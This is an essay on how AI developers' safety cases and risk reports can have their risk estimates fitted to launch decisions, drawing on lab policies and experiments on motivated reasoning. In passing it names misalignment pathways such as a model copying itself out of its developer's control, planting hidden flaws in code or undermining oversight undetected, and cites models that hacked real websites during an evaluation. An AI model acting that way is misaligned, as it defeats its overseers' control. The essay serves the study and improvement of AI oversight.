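# How AI labs can keep the risk estimates in safety cases from being fitted to a launch decision

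## Safety cases, risk estimates and who decides on a launch

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish assessments of how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon or an AI system sabotaging the people who oversee it. Each company relies on its own assessment when it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Employees write most of these assessments, and their employer gains when an assessment supports a launch. The resulting risk estimates may still be accurate, but someone may have adjusted them to fit the launch, perhaps without noticing.

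### The documents and their vocabulary

A *scaling policy* is a company's published rules for what safeguards and decisions its models' abilities require. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had published such a policy by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the earliest one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still the latest on the company's page when it was updated on December 2. The policy is now looser because, since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry,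 which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a scaling policy calls for stronger safeguards or a different decision. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential. For such models, the company plans to filter what users can ask and receive, and to tighten security. Some thresholds include numbers. Anthropic would count AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. The second test requires someone to judge how fast progress would have been without the AI.

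A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires Google DeepMind to add one to its risk assessment when a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", the framework's name for the more serious thresholds. A model reaches one such level if it can help with major cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm. In a simple safety case, a developer might argue that the model refuses harmful requests in testing and attempts to trick it mostly fail, so attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards and the release adds acceptably little risk.

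A *risk report* states how much risk a developer's models pose. Unlike a safety case, which fails if it can't show that a system is safe enough, a risk report can serve its purpose even if it finds that the risk is high. The current example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers three threats in 186 pages and applies to models as of July 15.

Both kinds of document contain a *risk estimate*, a judgment of how likely a harm is, given as a number, a range or a graded word. In August Anthropic estimated that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, roughly those that act against their developers' intentions, was "low".

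### Numbers, ranges and graded words

An estimator could express the yearly chance of a catastrophe as, for example, a number such as 1 in 1,000, a range such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, or a word such as "low". Anthropic's headline estimates use words. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". Six months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its broad estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The test in Google's framework is whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* it is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The answers are verdicts more than grades, since a reader learns that the risk is below a threshold but not what the threshold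 is.

Anthropic's August report goes further than a single word, and its method is worth following. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the steps. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or planting hidden flaws in code. It then splits the risk along those pathways by type of misalignment and treats each type as a product of three factors:

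$$\text{covered risk} = \sum_{k} p_k \times h_k \times u_k$$

Here *p* is the probability that misalignment of type *k* occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. The factors receive these grades:

| Type of misalignment | Probability (*p*) | Harm if it occurs (*h*) | Share not stopped (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high (already observed) | low | low |
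| Unknown, across many situations | very low | no grade | somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | low (graded jointly with harm) | low (graded jointly with probability) | low |

Two further terms, for pathways missing from the list and for deliberately engineered misalignment, are also "low". Much of this depends on a prior claim that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without being detected. If they were good at it, seeing no sabotage would be weak evidence that there was none.

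Verbal grades can't be multiplied the way numbers can. Suppose both the probability and the share not stopped are "low". Their product is 1 in 10,000 if "low" means 1 percent, and 1 in 100 if it means 10 percent. Two readers can therefore accept every grade in the table and reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the decomposition an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only if one can measure the parts. The final grade was also a judgment rather than a calculation. By Anthropic's account, as thezvi quotes it, the claims imply a "very low" covered risk, but the company settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown. That adjustment was cautious, but another team could have made it differently.

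A decent argument for using words instead of numbers is that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to compute a rate, and a figure like 0.3 percent would suggest more precision than the evidence can support. A wide range would avoid that problem and still give readers numbers they could use in calculations and check later.

### Who approves what

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Colleagues then comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on any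 deployment or development plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they share it, their decision and the internal comments with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's management.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether a risk estimate is sound and whether to launch, so a chief executive who wants to launch also judges the argument for launching. The officer interprets the policy where it is unclear, and the two of them propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted an estimate, but any pressure to do so would fall on these two people.

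The policy also contains some checks. The board and the Trust see the criticisms that colleagues raised, so the two decision-makers cannot hide them. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. External review is guaranteed only in certain cases. However, most of these checks apply after the decision has been made. The board can object when it learns of an approved launch, but reversing a decision is harder than withholding consent.

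Anthropic sometimes justifies going ahead by "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the order changes, and the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The rule is sensible, since it is easy to resort to a comparison with competitors when the absolute risk looks bad. But somebody has to decide whether the argument played a "major" role, and the two people whose authority would shrink are well placed to influence that judgment.

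Anthropic may also write its assessment of an internal deployment after it has already decided to deploy the model. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each new model. A public release that is significantly more capable than its predecessors requires a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, that analysis can come up to 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The next risk report must then discuss whether internal deployments made since the last report still look reasonable.

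At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders from different departments reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. This arrangement dates from April 2025, but in May 2026, when it published a separate document about legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The recommendation adds a visible step between estimate and decision, and leaves a record of the group's view if leadership overrules it. But the group's members are company leaders themselves, with much the same stake in a launch.

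OpenAI has restructured its Preparedness team. According to Calcalist, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told the public to expect "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Closer contact should give risk assessors better information about a model, but it also means they work more closely with the people who want to release it.

At Google DeepMind, an outsider cannot tell who decides on a launch. Under version 3.1 of the company's framework, from April 2026 and the latest the company lists, a model that has reached a threshold can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but Google does not name that function. The governance section is one paragraph long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*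 calls the section "thin" and notes the continued reliance on internal judgment. Google also allows the marginal-risk argument, which means that if a competitor's public model is as capable and less well protected, assessors may count that towards finding the risk of a release acceptable. Relying heavily on this argument has no stated effect on who approves a release at Google, whereas at Anthropic it moves the approval up to the board.

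### Backward fitting and what it is not

*Backward fitting* means choosing the inputs, methods or wording of a risk estimate so that it permits a decision already preferred, whether or not anyone intends it. A useful test is to ask what the same team, with the same evidence, would have written at a company that preferred not to launch. If they would have written "moderate" instead of "low", the preference for launching influenced the estimate.

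Suppose a model completes 40 percent of the steps towards a dangerous task under one testing method and 60 percent under another, and nobody said beforehand which result would count. A team facing a launch deadline finds reasons to trust the method that gave the lower result. Each reason may be defensible, and everyone on the team may sincerely believe the estimate.

That sincerity separates the ordinary case from *strategic misrepresentation*, which is knowingly giving a false forecast to win approval. An engineer who privately believes the risk is 5 percent but writes 1 percent has misrepresented it, and a leaked email or a colleague's testimony could reveal the higher estimate. In a sincere case of backward fitting, the author believes the number they wrote, so there is no hidden estimate to expose, and punishing liars does little to prevent it. The categories overlap when someone deliberately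 picks the convenient method, and the two can look identical from outside.

An honest revision can resemble backward fitting, because in both cases an estimate changes when a decision is near. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left filters against biological-weapons content switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. After the gap came to light, the company downgraded its February verdict on chemical and biological risk in its August report. The estimate changed after new evidence appeared and in a direction inconvenient for the company, which makes fitting an unlikely explanation. A risk estimate can also fall for honest reasons. The test is whether the estimators would have given the same weight to equally strong evidence pointing the other way.

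Changes to the rules raise the same problem. thezvi accepts that a company must sometimes relax a threshold, since companies won't adopt strict rules if they can never loosen them. But thezvi wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases".

A company can openly judge that the benefits of a launch outweigh the risks without changing its risk estimate. It could write that it puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent, expects large medical benefits, and will launch. Many readers would find that appalling, and they would know exactly what to object to. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain whether, and if so why, the company believes the benefits justify the risks. A company that fits its estimate to the launch decision can avoid making that argument, because a risk rated "very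 low" hardly needs justifying.

Calling a risk "acceptable" can combine an estimate of its size with a judgment about whether it is worth taking. Google decides whether a risk is "acceptable" partly by asking whether safeguards are proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". An assessor who thinks the risk is small and one who thinks it is considerable but worth taking could both sign a finding that it is acceptable.

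Even a candid company may be unable to tell whether its model has crossed one of these thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It is unclear whether a company with nothing to launch would have reached the same finding. Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report written to the standard that applies above the threshold, so that less depended on the finding.

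## How a risk estimate gets fitted to a decision

Estimators must make many choices with little to guide them, such as whether a model has crossed a loosely worded threshold. Most readers never learn that these choices were made. A team that wants to launch can make all of them in favor of launching without writing anything false.

### An invented calculation

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to release a model with strong biological knowledge. Its policy forbids the release if the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack that depends on the model exceeds 1 in 10,000. The estimators multiply four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. They estimate a 0.5 chance that a group tries to use the model for such an attack, a 0.2 chance that the group gets past the safeguards, a 0.1 chance that the model then supplies what the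 group was missing, and a 0.1 chance that the attack succeeds on a catastrophic scale.

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

The result is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The team goes back over its work and revises each factor:

| Factor | Old value | New value | Reason for the change | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group tries | 0.5 | 0.25 | Many groups on the list only ever talked, so the team counts those with laboratory training | 1 in 2,000 |
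| It gets past the safeguards | 0.2 | 0.1 | A new filter stops half of the tricks that used to work | 1 in 4,000 |
| The model supplies what was missing | 0.1 | 0.05 | In a trial, novices using the model still got stuck on practical steps | 1 in 8,000 |
| The attack succeeds | 0.1 | 0.05 | Most past attackers failed at the last stage | 1 in 16,000 |

The release now passes. An expert might well agree with any single row on its own, but the rows are inconsistent with each other. If the team counts only groups with laboratory training, a trial with novices is weak evidence about those groups, and their attacks should be more likely to succeed, not less. A reviewer who checks one factor at a time would miss both problems.

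The team also looked only for reasons to lower the estimate. It could have noted that a group may try again after failing, and that people who find a way round a filter tend to share it. If the team had doubled two factors for those reasons and halved the other two, the estimate would have stayed at 1 in 1,000.

Splitting a risk into more factors makes this kind of drift harder to notice. To reduce the total tenfold, the team must cut each of four factors by about 44 percent, but with eight factors a cut of 25 percent in each is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar sensitivity in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and 95 percent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 percent confidence in each. At 98 percent each, the total would be only 87 percent. Probably no one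 can tell 98 from 99.3 percent by judgment, yet that difference could decide whether the case succeeds. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that several separate arguments for the same claim might do better.

### Deciding what counts as risk

Leaving a threat out of a calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The invented example covers only outside groups. If a rogue employee adds a risk of 1 in 5,000, the total is over the limit no matter how low the four factors are.

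Lists of threats change from one report to the next. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report covered nine pathways to catastrophe, which METR listed in its review, including leaks that sabotage the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic named eight, leaving out those leaks, and added a heading for "other pathways". The company may have had good reasons, and the change alone is not evidence of fitting. thezvi objects that the misalignment section of the August report deals with harm that an AI intends and omits damage it does incidentally while pursuing some other goal.

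A developer can also leave out a threat because nobody understands it well. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticised Anthropic for doing this with highly persuasive AI in its March 2025 policy. They aren't neutral, since they expect that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster if anyone built it with today's understanding, but their argument doesn't depend on that view. Poor understanding of a threat is no reason to think it small, and a company that omits a threat should say how large it could be.

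Changing the period an estimate covers can also make it fit a decision. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 1 in 12,000 a month, which would pass the limit if nobody had written down that the limit was yearly. Few people would try that with a number, but a word like "low" is often used without stating a period. A yearly estimate may also cover only part of the time a model is in use. A risk of 1 in 16,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 5,300 over three years.

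Estimators also choose the period from which they take evidence. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) set a cut-off date and excluded most evidence from after deployment. Authors need a cut-off to finish a report, but an early one lets them leave out whatever users discover later. The August 2026 report's cut-off was a month before publication, a gap that thezvi said would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while".

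Then someone has to define the harm. An estimate for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people will be lower than one for attacks that kill at least 100, and an estimator could defend either cut-off. thezvi accepted Anthropic's claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but only for active, catastrophic harm, a definition that excludes plenty of smaller harm.

### Testing and knowing when to stop

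How dangerous a model looks in a test depends partly on how hard the testers try. *Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who can try ten times and recognise a success will get one about 89 percent of the time. A tester could correctly report either figure.

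When testers put little effort into getting a model to perform well, it scores low, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the model is weak. A test result shows only that a model can do at least that much. Collman and colleagues reviewed five company frameworks, most of them from early 2025, and found that several treated the result as the model's full ability.

The choice of test can matter as much as the effort put into testing. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above the company's Mythos 5 on a general capability index. thezvi estimated that gap at about a month of progress and suspected that this was too low. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic published both results, but a company that wanted to present a model as a small step could have led with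 the index and put the other test in an appendix. Constantin reports that Anthropic's clearest tests have also saturated, meaning that they no longer register gains in ability. Assessors then have to rely on evidence that leaves more room for judgment.

Someone must also decide when the testing is finished. Testing usually stops after a reassuring result, but after an alarming one, people look for a bug in the test. They may well find one, but nobody looks as hard for the bugs that made a model seem safe, so those stay in. Barrett and colleagues point out that in car electronics and aircraft software, standards can set how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Developers of frontier AI have no such standard and decide for themselves how much to do.

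### Awkward evidence and movable limits

Estimators must decide how much weight to give evidence that fits badly with the conclusion. thezvi cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company noticed only during a later review. An estimator could treat this as a fault in one test setup and leave the risk estimate alone. Or the estimator could take it as a sign that Anthropic misses things it expects to catch, which would weaken every argument of the form "we would have noticed". When Anthropic discovered that its biological filters had been off for contractors, it took the broader view and concluded that other, similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

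Honest experts can disagree about such weights. Much of the unpublished evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. When evidence is this ambiguous, people's preference for one answer can easily influence how they interpret it.

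A company can also change the limit. In the invented example, raising it to 1 in 1,000 would allow the release with the original four factors. Companies do revise their thresholds, but readers can compare the old text with the new. It is harder to see how assessors interpret a threshold whose wording stays the same. Anthropic acknowledged in a policy update that readers could take its test for a doubling of AI progress to mean twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and it specified the rate of progress. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress, because experiments also need computing power, so the same model might cross the threshold on one reading but not the other.

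In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer has most reason to want to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would disrupt the developer's plans. Under Anthropic's older policy, crossing the threshold could have meant a pause, which, as GovAI notes, gave the company an incentive not to declare a crossing.

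### Picking from several assessments

An estimate can end up fitted to a decision even if nobody shades a single factor. Suppose that a careful assessment of some model has a 10 percent chance of coming out under the limit, depending on which experts and methods go into it. The company commissions five independent assessments and relies on the most favourable. Its chance of getting at least one pass is

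$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

or about 41 percent. All five assessors may have done honest work, and the one whose report the company publishes may not know that the other four exist. In practice assessments share data and methods, so five of them would usually give a chance somewhere between 10 and 41 percent.

A single team can also fit a risk estimate to a decision. If it can choose between two test sets, two ways of prompting the model and two scoring rules, it has eight possible analyses. Often a team runs one, finds the result odd, changes something that did look questionable, and stops once the result seems reasonable. Hardly any team runs all eight and picks the best. Running a new assessment because the safeguards have improved is different, since the system has changed and the old result no longer applies.

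### What a reader can learn from "low"

A reader who sees only the final word has to ask how often this company would have written "low" about a dangerous model. Suppose the reader starts out thinking that a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. A careful assessment process gives the grade "low" to 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

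$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{"low"}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 0.011$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and the process grades 9,025 safe models and 100 dangerous ones as "low". A reader who sees a "low" grade can then lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent.

Suppose that pressure to launch leads the company to grade 80 percent of dangerous models as "low". The grade then covers 400 dangerous models and the same 9,025 safe ones, so the probability that a model is dangerous falls only from 5 percent to about 4.2 percent once it is graded "low". The report might match the careful one word for word. It gives no reason to think that the model is dangerous, but it should barely lower the reader's estimate of the risk.

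A lab could make a dangerous model much more likely to be cleared just by picking the most favorable of several careful assessments. If each assessment has a 20 percent chance of clearing the model, the chance that at least one of seven independent assessments clears it is 79 percent.

A worse grade from such a company is still very informative. Pressure to launch would probably also raise the share of safe models graded "low", say to 99 percent. Only 95 safe models and 100 dangerous ones would then get a worse grade, so a model with a worse grade would have about a 51 percent chance of being dangerous.

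These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI company. To measure the real rates, someone would need a set of models known to be dangerous and a record of how the company had graded each one.

### Numbers and graded words

A numerical estimate can be fitted to a decision as easily as a verbal one, since every step of the invented example was numerical. But numbers make an estimate easier to challenge, because a critic can ask why 0.2 became 0.1, and a later reader can compare this year's figure with last year's.

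Verbal ratings make that comparison difficult. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Readers can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tripled. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of a system card, the document that describes a model and its testing, to match the main text. This looks like a drafting slip. But in August, according to a Claude model that reviewed the report with access to internal messages, the same one-word difference was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Outsiders can't tell how far apart the two sides were, because they don't know where "very low" ends.

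It is also harder to see how the parts of an argument combine when the estimates are given in words. In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It gives four lines of evidence, and says that two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately strong lines of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at even and each line of evidence, taken alone, divides them by three. The probability falls to about 1 percent if the four are independent, but only to 25 percent if they all rest on the same assumption and so are worth no more together than one alone. Several of Anthropic's arguments do share an assumption, that its models are bad at hiding misbehaviour. If the company had used numbers, it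 would have had to say how much overlap it allowed for.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish figures even if they are guesses, and to update them as understanding improves. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels that would make it stop. Barrett and colleagues are less confident that anyone can produce credible numbers for AI yet, though they found that trying to can improve a safety case. They also describe a trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it, which a single figure can hide. A developer can have modest confidence in a strong claim, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", or more confidence in a weaker one. A figure needs the exact claim beside it, because a headline that combined the strong claim with the confidence that applies to the weaker one would mislead readers, even if both came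 from the same careful analysis.

### Traces of fitting

Fitting can leave patterns that an outsider could look for, the best known being a cluster of results just under a limit. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, and a company's estimates for a dozen models all fell between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 16,000 with none slightly above the limit, a reader would have reason to be suspicious. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat produced a pattern like this when they were paid by the factories they inspected. But a company would produce the same cluster honestly if it added safeguards until its estimate passed and then stopped, which is how a limit is supposed to work. To tell the two apart, a reader would have to know whether the safeguards changed between drafts or only the assumptions did.

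Another sign is a series of revisions that all move the estimate in the same direction. If honest revisions were equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, four in a row would all lower it only 1 time in 16. In the invented example, that would be a modest reason for doubt. But careful teams often start with pessimistic assumptions and relax them as results come in, so their estimates tend to fall too.

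A late change of method is also suspicious, especially if it comes after a bad result and shortly before a launch. But most results arrive shortly before a launch, when people look at the method most closely. A planned test missing from the report may have failed for technical reasons.

A conclusion that goes further than its evidence looks bad, but it may still be right. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the February 2026 report that the risk was very low, but did not consider Anthropic's support for that conclusion adequate. A company might write such a report because it settled on the answer first, or because its staff knew more than they wrote down.

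Several of these signs together are stronger evidence than one, unless a single innocent explanation covers them all. A real improvement in safeguards, for example, could explain both a cluster of estimates under the limit and a run of falling estimates, but not a missing test. For now, AI companies give outsiders little material in which to look for these signs. Risk reports are few, and grades such as "low" don't show whether an estimate fell just inside a limit. Successive drafts would be far more useful, because a reviewer could see which reasons for raising an estimate the team had considered and then dropped.

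## Experiments on motivated reasoning in expert judgment

Psychologists can test for motivated reasoning by giving two groups the same evidence, randomly assigning which answer each group has reason to want, and measuring how much the groups' estimates differ. Outside readers of a risk report can't make this comparison because they can't see what the same team would have written if it had wanted a different answer.

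### Wanting a conclusion and needing a reason

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the research and argued that people look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they find one. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, and may think of reasons why their personality suits them to study. They don't notice that they searched only part of their memory, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it.

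If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning distorts estimates more when the evidence can support a wider range of conclusions. Few estimators could persuade themselves that a model is harmless after watching it repeatedly complete a dangerous task. But when the clearest tests no longer register gains and the threshold is loosely worded, an estimator can plausibly defend several different risk grades.

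Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 how people can arrive at such a defence without inventing anything. Decision Science News describes one experiment in which participants judged a student by turning over cards with unflattering information about him, stopping when they had made up their minds. Participants who liked the student kept turning cards, looking for something favourable, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes another experiment, in which people were told that a paper strip would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some believed that a change of colour meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who believed a change meant they were healthy waited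 longer before accepting the result. A team that reruns an alarming evaluation but accepts a reassuring one at once behaves in much the same way.

But extra scrutiny of bad news is sometimes reasonable. A person who feels well has some reason to doubt a test strip that indicates illness, just as a team with a dozen reassuring results has some reason to doubt a single alarming one. To separate motive from reasonable doubt, an experiment needs people who have no earlier evidence either way and are given a preference at random.

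### A mock lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments in which participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. A motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and another the driver, and both knew that they had the same file. Each predicted how much a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, so both did better by settling early. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Across the series, the motorcyclists' predictions of the award were on average almost twice as high as the drivers'.

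Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the case file, and others only after they had read it, predicted the award and judged what was fair. Autor (2006), in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, gives the reasoning behind this design: it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once one has made it. Consistent with this, people who learned their side late showed no self-serving bias and settled more often.

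Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, looked for a remedy that would work even when people know their side from the start, as they do in real disputes. Their 98 business students, in 49 pairs, all learned their roles before reading the case. In 23 of the pairs, both people then had to write down the weaknesses in their own side's case. Only one of those pairs (4 percent) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35 percent). The average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $21,800 in the other pairs but about $4,700 in the pairs that listed weaknesses, which is small enough to be chance. Nobody showed the lists to the other side, so participants lost nothing by being candid.

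The instructions also warned participants that people in disputes often overlook their own weak points and then find the ruling worse than they expected. The warning alone probably did not produce the result, because when the same researchers told people about the bias in earlier work, it changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. A more troublesome possibility is that the students guessed what the experimenters wanted and adjusted their predictions to match. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tied course grades to the outcome of the negotiation partly to reduce it.

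A reminder to be neutral seems to reduce bias as little as a warning does. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two American law schools argue a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one acted as a judge. Afterwards, about 50 percent of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 percent of the judges. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, and a class that had known for five days was no more biased. Before predicting, some students saw a message asking for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the message and 31 without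 it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but too few students saw the message to rule out a useful effect.

Spamann also cites a 2018 study by Mark Schweizer that removed the bias by having participants estimate each ingredient of a probability calculation separately and then showing them the result. This seems to conflict with the worry that splitting a risk into factors makes fitting easier, but the order of events may explain the difference. In the invented example of the biological attack, the team saw that the total exceeded the limit and then revised the factors. Splitting a risk may protect an estimate only if the estimators settle the factors before anyone knows the total.

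### Advising one side, then judging impartially

A risk estimator, unlike a lawyer, is supposed to be neutral. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set a client's interest aside when they are paid to. They put 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same material about a company that was for sale. The advisers reported to their clients, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw. They earned a bonus if this valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

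| Private valuation | Buyer's adviser | Seller's adviser | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment varying the advisers' pay | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $13.7 million |
| Experiment varying closeness to the client | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $13.9 million |

Some advisers received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for future business. The form of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. Flat-fee advisers gained nothing if the client did well and could earn money by being accurate, but their valuations still favoured the client. The second row comes from another 112 people, and all the advisers among them received a flat fee. Some of these advisers never met their client, some only exchanged papers, and some chatted for a few minutes first. The valuations of those who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4 million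 on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that bias can persist without a financial motive, so removing a launch bonus from an estimator's pay would not be enough to make the estimate neutral. It doesn't show that money is irrelevant, because each pay scheme covered only about 19 advisers and the sums were a few dollars, whereas an employee of an AI company may hold shares worth a great deal. It also can't show whether the bias came from having a client or from having already given the client a number, because the private valuation always came second. An estimator who has worked on a company's earlier risk reports is in both positions.

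The advisers knew that their roles had affected their judgment, but they underestimated by how much. In the experiment on pay, the sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuation by $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered it by $0.1 million. These estimates explain only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In the other experiment, 57 percent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent were. An estimator's sincere statement that they have corrected for their own bias is therefore weak evidence that they have corrected for it enough.

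Moore and colleagues also gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases that accounting rules did not settle. They used the answers of the 130 who gave permission. Half of the auditors read that they had been hired by the company they were judging, and half that they had been hired by an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time, and the second 21 percent. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

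Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but it came from only a written statement about an imaginary client. The auditors also had reason to watch for bias. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

### When having to answer for an estimate helps

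Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that making people answerable for their judgments improves those judgments only under narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before they form a view, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He added that people must also respect the audience and not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

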